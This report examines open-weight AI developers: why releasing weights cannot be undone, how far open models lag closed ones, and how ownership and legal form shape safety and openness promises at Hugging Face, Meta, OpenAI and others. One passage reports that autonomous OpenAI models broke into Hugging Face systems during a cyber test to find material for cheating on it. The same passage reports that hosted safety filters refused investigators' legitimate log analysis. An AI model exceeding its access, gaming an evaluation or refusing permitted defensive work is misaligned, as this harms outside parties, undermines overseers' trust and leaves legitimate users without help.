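# Open-source AI companies and their safety commitments: the role of mission and governance

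## What an openly developed model is, and why its release cannot be undone

Some companies, research institutes and volunteer projects publish the AI models they build, so that anyone can download, run and change them. Other companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Developers of both kinds make safety commitments, which are public statements of what they will or will not do about a risk, specific enough for an outsider to check. A company that sells access can promise to watch for misuse and act on what it sees. A developer that has published its model cannot promise this for the copies, so its commitments must mostly concern decisions it makes before release: what to train the model on, how to test it, which models to withhold, and on what terms to publish the rest. Much may therefore depend on who makes these decisions and on the mission, ownership and internal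 rules they work under.

### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which the developer's training process adjusts until the model gives useful output. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines weights as the learned parameters that, combined with a model's architecture, produce an output from an input. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on material they choose, and this costs far less than training a model from scratch.

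Most people use AI models through hosted access and never handle the weights. They type a request into an app, which sends it to servers run by the developer or another provider and returns an answer. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's own service. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

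Developers can build safeguards against harmful use into the model itself or into the service that hosts it. Training a model to decline certain requests puts the safeguard in the weights. A developer that hosts the model can also filter requests and answers, monitor for patterns of abuse, and close accounts. These service-level safeguards are not included when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

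### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, but its training data and code may or may not be public. Open-source AI is a stricter category. The Open Source Initiative's definition, published as version 1.0 in October 2024, requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make these freedoms usable in practice, the developer must release what a practitioner would want for modifying the system. The definition lists the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

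That last requirement was a compromise. A developer need not publish data that it cannot lawfully share, such as patient records, but it must describe where the data came from and how it selected and processed it. It must also list any training data that is public or for sale and say how to get it. Some people wanted access to all training data, for reproducibility and security. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

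OLMo, the model family of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the usual example of the stricter kind. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo passed, as did Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Initiative presents these results as part of the drafting, not as certificates, and it does not review individual models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, is a current open-weight model. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes it as open-source and as the largest such model in the world, then explains that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. The term is commonly used this loosely. Xinhua reports that Moonshot released the weights, a technical report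 and key training infrastructure for the earlier Kimi K3; the Initiative would also want a description of the training data.

The definition contains no safety conditions. The Initiative treats responsible development as a separate matter and says that nothing in the definition prevents it. That is true of most safety measures, but the definition does rule out restrictions on use. If a developer's licence includes an acceptable-use policy that forbids, say, weapons research, it no longer grants use for any purpose, and the model falls outside the definition. Developers who meet the definition therefore give up a safety measure that other open developers keep. But because they release their code and a full description of their data, outsiders can check their claims about what went into the model instead of taking their word for it.

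### What a developer gives up

CBS News reports that Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Each of these steps depends on the model running on machines that Anthropic controls.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses controls that a company has over a hosted model. It can't see the requests or answers of people who run downloaded copies, so it has little basis for blocking misuse. It also has no accounts to close, and users can leave out any filter it supplies with the weights. When someone finds a gap in a hosted safeguard, the company can close it for all its customers at once. An open developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, which those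 exploiting the gap have the least reason to do. The developer can delete its own download page, but not the copies on other people's disks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers much the same list in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and concludes that release permanently removes these options. For models with dangerous capabilities, it describes a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

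A downloaded model includes the safeguards that its developer trained into the weights. But anyone who has the weights can change them, and AISI judges that refusal training is often easy to reverse. Copies of many models are circulating with the refusals removed. Even in unaltered copies of the recent open-weight models that AISI tested, the safeguards did little to block its cyber tasks.

A developer loses control over the released copies of its model, but not over any service it runs itself. Moonshot sells hosted access to Kimi K3 and can monitor and block use there, as can any other company that runs the model for customers. A commitment about the hosted service therefore has some value, but it covers only people who choose to use that service.

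Permanence is also much of what people like about open weights. According to AISI, an organisation can run the model privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt it to a task, and build on it knowing that nobody will change or retire it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights. A developer that could switch off every copy would solve the misuse problem but remove a good part of the reason for downloading the model.

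The remaining difference is that a closed developer can release a model while unsure about it and correct mistakes later, whereas an open developer has to be right before release. The open developer also has to be right about more, because people can apply new tools and techniques to the same file years later.

### Who the open developers are

Models are the main business of start-ups such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, maker of the GLM models) in China, and Mistral in France. Large technology firms also publish weights, usually alongside closed products. Google has the open-weight Gemma models and the closed Gemini. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 but keeps its flagship models closed. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most popular open ones, but the company has offered some of its largest models only through its own service. All of these companies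 count as open developers in this report, so one company can have two quite different sets of commitments to keep. Open developers also include non-profit institutes such as Ai2, and collaborative research projects such as BigScience, which made the BLOOM model, and BigCode, which made StarCoder2.

Hosting platforms stand between developers and users. The largest is Hugging Face, where both upload models for others to download. According to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's autumn survey, the platform holds over three million public models, of which more than 170,000 derive from Qwen. The people who make such variants are the least visible actors and perhaps the most numerous. A model's behaviour in use may depend as much on one of them, who never signed any commitment, as on the company that trained the original.

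Chinese developers lead this field in late 2026. They hold most of the top places in Hugging Face's popularity ranking, according to 凤凰网科技, so an account of open developers' promises that covered only American and European firms would leave out most of the popular models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cites the platform's data to put their share of a year's downloads at 41%, the largest of any country. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, Chinese labs accounted for 73% of the text processed in the week to 3 December and American labs for 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which relays a CNBC story. The OpenRouter figures mix open and closed models and reflect the habits of developers. Among ordinary consumers, American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter, according to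 the same story. American firms are also responding to the Chinese lead in open models. Amazon has just released its first open-weight model, and Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family.

### How far open models lag behind

How much an irreversible release matters depends on what the model can do. The usual measure of open models' capability is how many months they take to match the best closed models.

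In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. On the index it averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. If its score must actually be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not always release their best work. A plausible reason for the weaker private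 results is that open developers tune more aggressively to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, with the caution that private testers often use open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

For a safety commitment, how far open models trail closed ones in dangerous capabilities matters more than how far they trail on average. In July 2026 AISI measured this gap for cyber tasks only. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer exercises, which require carrying an attack through a simulated network, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. One of these networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert some 20 hours.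 AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, so it had narrowed. AISI describes the gap as the time that defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

The gap may since have widened again. AISI had warned that open developers might not soon match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability made by two closed models from April 2026. When AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but stayed well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects newer estimates of the general lag. Mozilla put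 it at three to six months in September, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven for GLM-5.3, or perhaps nine after allowing for tighter chip controls. Hugging Face's autumn report gives two to five months. These figures rest on different tests, so averaging them would be misleading. All are under a year, however, so if a closed developer finds a capability worrying enough to guard today, an open developer is likely to face the decision of whether to release it fairly soon.

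### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 made this a political question. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), its performance came close to that of the best American models at a fraction of the price, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). AI News (2026) counted about two dozen organisations that signed on the first day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later ones.

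Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, create competition at every level from chips to applications, and spare customers from depending on a single supplier. They grant that the risks are "real and distinct" because developers cannot control released weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than one company can. They add that closed models can also fail or be broken into without outsiders noticing, and that when there are only a few closed providers, each is a single point of failure. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid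 premature restrictions.

AI News points out that the signatories cite no figures for how well the open-source security argument carries over to AI, and that the chip and hardware makers among them sell more equipment whichever lab produces the weights. The analogy with software is also weak when it comes to fixes. A patch for open-source software protects the users who install it, but the person who would have to install a fix for a dangerous capability in a published model may be the one misusing the model. The letter is not a safety commitment, since the signatories promise nothing about their own releases.

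On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. To reconstruct the attack, its staff needed a model to read a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions, which contained many real attack commands. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

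This is good evidence that a defender can need a model that no provider can block. But it is only one case, and vetted access to a less restricted hosted model might also have served the investigators. Hugging Face said that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The attack came from closed models, which OpenAI confirmed were its own. They had broken in during a test of their cyber abilities, looking for material that would let them cheat on it. That supports the signatories' point that being closed does not by itself make a model safe. However, OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, which no developer can do for weights running on a stranger's machine. AISI had also just found GLM-5.2 to be the most capable open model at cyber tasks, and attackers can use whatever made it useful to Hugging Face's investigators.

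Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published, and he agrees with much of the letter. He rejects a ban on open-weight models, says that his company never sought one, and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepts the letter's points about access and customer control and, at least for some uses, about competition. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. That restriction would shield companies like his own from competition, but he says that this has never been his aim. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, a risk that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights.

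Misuse is Amodei's secondary concern, but he does think open weights are potentially riskier in this respect, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw a released model. The signatories had conceded nearly as much. The two sides disagree about whether wide access to a capability helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and his example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. The Hugging Face episode isn't relevant to this example, because the defenders there could match the attacker's speed by running their own software. The answer may well differ between fields, in which case neither side's general claim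 is much use to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model.

Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models add risk and whether their developers can reduce it. He adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible at least for biological weapons, because preventing them is also in China's interest.

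## Missions, owners and legal forms

Most open developers have a stated mission. Hugging Face's is "to democratize good machine learning". Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up that published the open-weight Inkling models in 2026, says its mission is to build AI that extends human will and judgment. A mission can influence a company even without legal force, because it attracts people who believe in it and who can cite it when they argue with their managers. Whether the company keeps to its mission when it conflicts with making money depends on who can change the mission, who can enforce it and who gains from dropping it, all of which vary with the company's legal form.

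### What each legal form binds

Many American AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its rules matter most here. An ordinary Delaware company usually states its mission only on its website, and management can rewrite it at will. Founders can put the mission into the charter, but the board and a majority of the shares can remove it. Users and the wider public can't sue to enforce the mission. Shareholders can sue the directors, but mainly for neglecting shareholders' interests as investors.

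Courts give directors wide discretion, so a board that thinks openness will eventually pay off is free to publish its models. It gets into legal trouble if it says that profit isn't its goal. The two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-ads site, tried to protect its public-service culture against eBay, which owned a minority stake. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down part of their defences, holding that directors of a for-profit company may not adopt a policy that openly aims at something other than the company's value to shareholders.

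A public benefit corporation has shareholders and can make profits, but its charter must name a public benefit. Its directors have to balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interest and the interests of other people the company affects. This protects directors who turn down money for the sake of the mission, but does much less to compel them to do so. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, not the people the mission is supposed to benefit. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Since 2020, a simple majority of the shares has been enough to turn a public benefit corporation into an ordinary one. Before then, it took two-thirds.

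Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. It published the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024, and by May it had given up its benefit corporation status. CNBC did not report the change until August 2025, so a company can apparently drop a legal duty to the public more than a year before the public hears of it.

A wholly owned subsidiary has one shareholder, its parent. The parent chooses the directors, can change the mission, is the only party that could sue to enforce it, and receives any profit from dropping it. Making the subsidiary a public benefit corporation would change little, since the parent would still hold all the shares. A parent that wants outsiders to believe a promise can sign a contract with someone outside the group or give an independent trust some of the board seats.

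A non-profit has no shareholders, so nobody can sell it and keep the proceeds. It must use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court if it doesn't. In theory, this is the strongest of the four forms. But attorneys general have many charities to watch, a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity is hard to breach, and a non-profit that trains models still needs somebody to pay for computing.

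### The sale of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an ordinary company that three French entrepreneurs founded in New York in 2016. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. For years, the company's fundraising was consistent with that view. Salesforce led its last funding round, in August 2023, and the other investors included Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, Google and Amazon, according to Observer. Competing chipmakers therefore all had a stake in a platform that served all of them. After that round, Hugging Face lived on its revenue. In June 2026, Delangue told Observer that the company didn't need to raise much, because it didn't spend money as fast as companies that build models.

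In 2025, Nvidia offered to invest $500 million in Hugging Face at a valuation of $7 billion, and Hugging Face turned it down. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, relays the Financial Times's explanation that Nvidia would have become the largest minority shareholder and the founders wanted the platform to keep its independence. Delangue has not confirmed the offer. He told reporters that coverage of the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality", but also said that the company had turned down plenty of acquisition offers.

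On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced it had agreed to buy all of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion is stock for employees who stay on, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times annual revenue and nearly three times the company's 2023 valuation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that this time Delangue had come to him, over the summer, and that they had settled the deal within weeks.

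Delangue says open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed more resources, scale and visibility, with OpenAI and Anthropic about to raise enormous sums on the stock market. He hopes to grow from 18 million users to 100 million. An analyst at S&P Global similarly says in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) that the platform probably needed more money. They may be right. Democratising machine learning doesn't strictly require independence, and Hugging Face may do more of it with Nvidia's money than it could alone.

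Still, if the Financial Times is right, the founders had recently thought that even a minority stake was too much for Nvidia. Only their opinion kept Nvidia out, and they later changed their minds. The developers who publish their models on the platform had no vote. Forlini quotes one of them, Eric Hartford, who makes the open-weight Dolphin models and regrets that Hugging Face never found a way for people like him to earn money from their work.

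### Nvidia's pledges and who could enforce them

Huang (2026) makes broad pledges in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*: the platform will stay open to the entire AI ecosystem and support open models from every builder. Developers will be free to choose their models, software frameworks, cloud providers and chips, and won't need Nvidia's computing power to build on Hugging Face or deploy through it. Nvidia also put three commitments into an 8-K, the form on which listed American companies report major events to investors. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks executives' promises, lists the commitments that the platform will stay open, that people can keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose, and that support for other chipmakers will continue. The filing omits the pledge that developers won't need Nvidia's computing power.

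All of these pledges are about access. An owner can leave a platform open to everyone and still favour its own products, and the pledges leave out the main ways of doing it:

- Search ranking. With more than 500 models on the platform, Nvidia is its largest contributor. Nothing in the pledges stops it from listing them first.
- Routing of requests. Hugging Face also passes users' requests on to outside companies that run the models. If a user doesn't pick a company, a default setting does, and Nvidia would control the default.
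- Speed. Social media commenters whom The Indian Express (2026) cites expect that Nvidia could arrange for models to run fastest on its own chips while supporting everyone else's.

Hartford worries about Transformers, a software library maintained by Hugging Face that he describes as the gatekeeper for new model releases. He thinks it already leans towards Nvidia, but only because most people use Nvidia chips. Under Nvidia's ownership there would be an incentive to tilt it further, and he adds that this needs no conspiracy. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia responds that models run on open programs such as vLLM and SGLang that already support every available chip. That is a decent answer about running a model someone has already chosen, but it doesn't address which models people come across or where their requests go by default.

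The pledges are easier to judge by asking which of them Nvidia would profit from breaking. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs models, and its biggest customers are designing their own chips. SiliconANGLE points out that thousands of specialised models, which many companies train and run for themselves, create more demand for computing than a few dominant closed services. An investor quoted by Axios says that Nvidia gains when competition pushes down the prices of models and cloud computing, because more of the money then reaches the chipmaker. So Nvidia has good reason to keep the platform open to every developer's models, including Chinese ones, and would probably keep that pledge without any enforcement. But it has an interest in breaking its pledges on rival chips, which also depend most on details like defaults and speed, where an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

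Developers who use Hugging Face have no contract that guarantees these pledges. Huang's announcement creates no trust or independent board to oversee them and puts no time limit on them. Even if the merger agreement included the pledges, Nvidia would own both parties to it after the sale, so nobody outside Nvidia could enforce them unless the sellers kept a right to do so. Investors can sue over a statement in a filing or blog post that was false when Nvidia made it, but a sincere promise doesn't become a false statement because the company later changes its mind.

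Delangue points to a different check in SiliconANGLE's report: "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it." Forking a project means copying its code and developing it separately, and SiliconANGLE regards the threat of this as the real governance mechanism. The threat works for Transformers, whose licence lets anyone copy it. The platform itself is harder to leave because people publish there to reach its 18 million users, who would not automatically move to a fork. A replacement would also need to store and serve several million models, so other large companies are the most likely to build one.

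Competition authorities could still make a pledge binding by demanding it as a condition of the sale. In October 2026 Reuters reported, in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, that the US Justice Department was asking about the deal. Officials asked about Hugging Face's competitors, whether Nvidia would capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", and how it might use the platform to harm rivals. The questions came up alongside an older investigation into Nvidia's conduct, which also covers its December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software runs many supercomputers. Nvidia promised continued open access in that case too. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* later reported that the department had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face deal, but Reuters' two unnamed sources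 described only inquiries, which Reuters said might lead to nothing.

*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says that France has its own antitrust probe of Nvidia, and The Indian Express writes that Europe may prove the harder test. As of 4 December 2026, no authority had cleared the sale, and the companies still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Competition law could plausibly cover search ranking and default routing, since a company that favours its own products there harms rivals, but it gives officials little reason to ask how the platform handles dangerous models.

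Nvidia's board accepted the resignation of Huang, who had made the pledges, on 11 November after revelations about his private life. It reinstated him on 23 November while an internal investigation continued, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s Vision for the New Nvidia*. In between, Delangue promised to keep fighting for open-source AI, and Mint reported doubts about whether Nvidia's open strategy would continue without Huang. The commitments in the 8-K stayed on file throughout, but a new chief executive could have dropped the whole policy without breaking any rule. That remains true at least until a regulator writes the policy into an order.

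### Meta and Stability AI

Meta is also an ordinary company, but Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he decides its policy on openness. Meta gave researchers the first Llama model in February 2023, and the weights leaked within days. It then made Llama 2 and its successors available to nearly everyone. In July 2024, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg committed the company to open models. He argued that giving them away would cost Meta little revenue, because it didn't make its money by selling access to models, and would keep it from depending on a competitor's closed system.

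A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised laboratory under Alexandr Wang, and did not release the new model's weights. Forlini now lists Meta among the major closed-source companies. Meta still signed the July letter supporting open weights, and in August it released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, while Zuckerberg called for the United States to lower its barriers to such models.

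None of this broke a legal obligation, and it may not have broken a promise. Zuckerberg had said in interviews in 2024 that Meta might hold back a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and releasing it seemed irresponsible. The 2024 essay rested on a business argument that stops holding once a company has spent so much on a model that it wants to sell access, because publishing the weights then costs it revenue. An outsider can't tell how much this motivated Meta's change of course and how much concern about safety did. Meta has published a safety framework with its own rules for withholding models, but the people who apply those rules also work for Zuckerberg.

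Stability AI, a London start-up, was founded on the idea of openness. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, used the slogan "AI by the people, for the people". In August 2022 the company and its partners published Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and use commercially, subject to a list of forbidden uses. Venture investors valued the company at about $1 billion that autumn, but it had trouble earning enough to pay for its computing. Mostaque resigned in March 2024 while investors were pressing for change. He said that he still held a majority of the votes and was leaving to work on decentralised AI, because building another centralised system would not beat the existing ones.

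In June 2024 investors put new money into Stability and installed Prem Akkaraju, who had run a visual-effects company, as chief executive. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, became executive chairman. The company turned towards tools for film, music and advertising. It had already begun charging businesses for some models, and that month it published Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under terms that barred commercial use without a paid licence. Users found the terms confusing and onerous, and Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, temporarily banned the model because of them. In July Stability relented and made its models free for anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue.

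Stability kept publishing weights but began charging larger businesses for them, which is a modest change considering how close it came to running out of money. The new owners could change the terms only for later models, because the licence on the first Stable Diffusion is irrevocable.

### Staying open and staying safe

Founders often treat openness and safety as a single goal in their missions, usually because they believe that wide access makes AI safer. Even if they are right in general, the two promises can conflict when a developer decides whether to release a particular model. This happened to Stability in October 2022, when it was holding back version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. Daniel Jeffries, then its chief information officer, wrote that regulators and the public wanted the company to deal with the harmful and illegal images people could make. Runway, a start-up whose researchers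 had helped to create the model, published the weights on Hugging Face without waiting. Stability asked Hugging Face to take them down, then withdrew the request.

Stability kept its promise to be careful by delaying the release, but this broke its promise to be open. After Runway published the weights, Stability chose openness, though it had little choice because people had already downloaded the file. The episode also shows that a mission can bind only the company that has it, since Runway had the weights too and had its own view on whether to release them.

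Nvidia's filing may contain a similar conflict. It pledges that people can keep uploading and downloading whatever models they choose, so removing a dangerous model would seem to breach the pledge. Nvidia surely doesn't mean it that literally, since hosting platforms always remove some material, but its pledges cover only openness. In his announcement, Huang says Nvidia's engineers can help improve safety, but he makes no promise about it.

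OpenAI has wavered on openness for longer than any other developer. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit, and its certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Few developers have put openness into a legal document, but the words "when applicable" left the decision to the directors. Within weeks, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to colleagues, in an email OpenAI published in 2024, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would probably reduce what it published.

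In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by present standards, so the caution now looks excessive, but OpenAI gave a reason that outsiders could dispute and changed course in response to evidence. Its motives for later restrictions are harder to judge. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through a paid service. In 2023 it left GPT-4's size and training data out of the model's technical report, citing both competition and safety. By then OpenAI had investors and a product to sell, so secrecy served its business as well as its safety promise, and outsiders cannot tell which motive was decisive.

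OpenAI's return to open weights also had mixed motives. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model drew attention to open developers in China, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that open source wasn't the company's highest priority. That August, after a delay for more safety tests, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

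OpenAI, meanwhile, wanted to turn its business, which a non-profit controlled, into a company with a more conventional ownership structure for investors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because the assets belonged to a charity, and after negotiations they allowed the change in October 2025, with conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and a committee of the foundation can halt a release.

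No attorney general could have asked this of Meta, which has no charitable assets to protect, so the non-profit form gave the public an enforcer in this case. The attorneys general chose to protect safety, but no one with comparable power defended the openness that OpenAI's founders wrote into its original certificate of incorporation. None of the conditions obliges OpenAI to publish any weights.

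Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, tries to settle in advance which of the two promises takes priority. Openness is the default, but safety can override it. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues for openness partly on the grounds that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, and that expertise would concentrate in a few laboratories without strong open models. But it rejects releasing weights indiscriminately. At each step the company means to choose "the most open option the evidence supports", which might be monitored access through its own servers, and to widen access as defences improve. When it released Inkling, the company judged that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

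The rule is clearer than most missions, and outsiders could use it to criticise a decision, but the company judges the evidence itself. Press reports at its launch described Thinking Machines as a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put caution ahead of profit, but for the reasons above only a shareholder could make them do so. Nvidia is one shareholder. According to The Indian Express, it has invested billions of dollars in open developers including Thinking Machines, Poolside and Reflection AI, partly so that they can keep buying its chips. Stan reports that Nvidia is discussing a takeover of Reflection or a larger stake in it. Such an investor will probably support a developer that wants to stay open, but it gains nothing obvious when a developer withholds a model.

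### Ownership and control compared

The table compares these companies with several others whose models are among the most downloaded. "Not public" means that the developer has made no clear public statement on the point, though an arrangement may still exist.

| Developer | Legal form | Controlling owner | Stated mission | Body that can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ordinary private company; Nvidia subsidiary if the sale closes | Not public; Nvidia after the sale | To democratise good machine learning | Management, which can also remove other developers' models |
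| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes | To bring personal superintelligence to everyone | Management; no independent body announced |
| Stability AI | Ordinary private company | Not public since the 2024 refinancing | At first, "AI by the people, for the people" | Not public |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Public benefit corporation, according to press reports | Mira Murati, according to 2025 press reports on her voting rights | To build AI that extends human will and judgment | Not public |
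| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | The foundation's safety and security committee |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Part of an ordinary listed company | No single owner; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | To make it easy to do business anywhere | Not public |
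| DeepSeek | Ordinary private company | Founder Liang Wenfeng, according to 2025 company records | To unravel the mystery of artificial general intelligence | Not public |
| Moonshot AI | Ordinary private company | Not public | To find the best conversion of energy into intelligence | Not public |
| Ai2 | Non-profit | None; a board governs it | To build AI that solves the world's biggest problems | Its board |

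The last column is mostly empty, which is a concern because these developers can't take a release back. OpenAI's committee is the only body in the table that sits outside company management and has an announced power to halt a release. Its independence is limited, since most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. The public knows least about the Chinese developers. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek would not become closed, and the company has kept publishing weights since, but this is one owner's stated intention, as Zuckerberg's was the same year.

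## How volunteer and non-profit projects decide on safety

Some open developers don't have the owner and chain of managers who decide what a company releases. BigScience, which built the BLOOM language model in 2021 and 2022, had more than a thousand registered participants, no shareholders and no legal existence of its own. BigCode, which built the StarCoder models for writing software, worked in much the same way. Both published unusually full accounts of how they made decisions. Both still had a good deal of hierarchy, mostly among the people who supplied the staff and the computers.

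### BigScience and the making of BLOOM

BigScience grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of Hugging Face, and the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They wanted researchers outside big companies to be able to build and examine a large language model. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) report in *BigScience* that the application for computing time already emphasised openness, inclusion and responsibility, so the founders had chosen the broad aims before most participants arrived.

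Participants worked in groups, each covering a subject such as data, evaluation or law. The organisers started with ten groups, but participants could set up new ones, so there were thirty by the end. A proposal usually began inside one group, whose chairs had to tell any other group it affected. Anyone in the project could read and comment on the working documents. Before going ahead, a group was supposed to deal with the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise.

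*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) describes the group's decision-making as consensus rather than unanimity. The group had to address all major objections but didn't have to persuade every objector, so an objection could delay a decision but not veto it. In a few cases, discussion stalled and participants asked a core organiser to decide.

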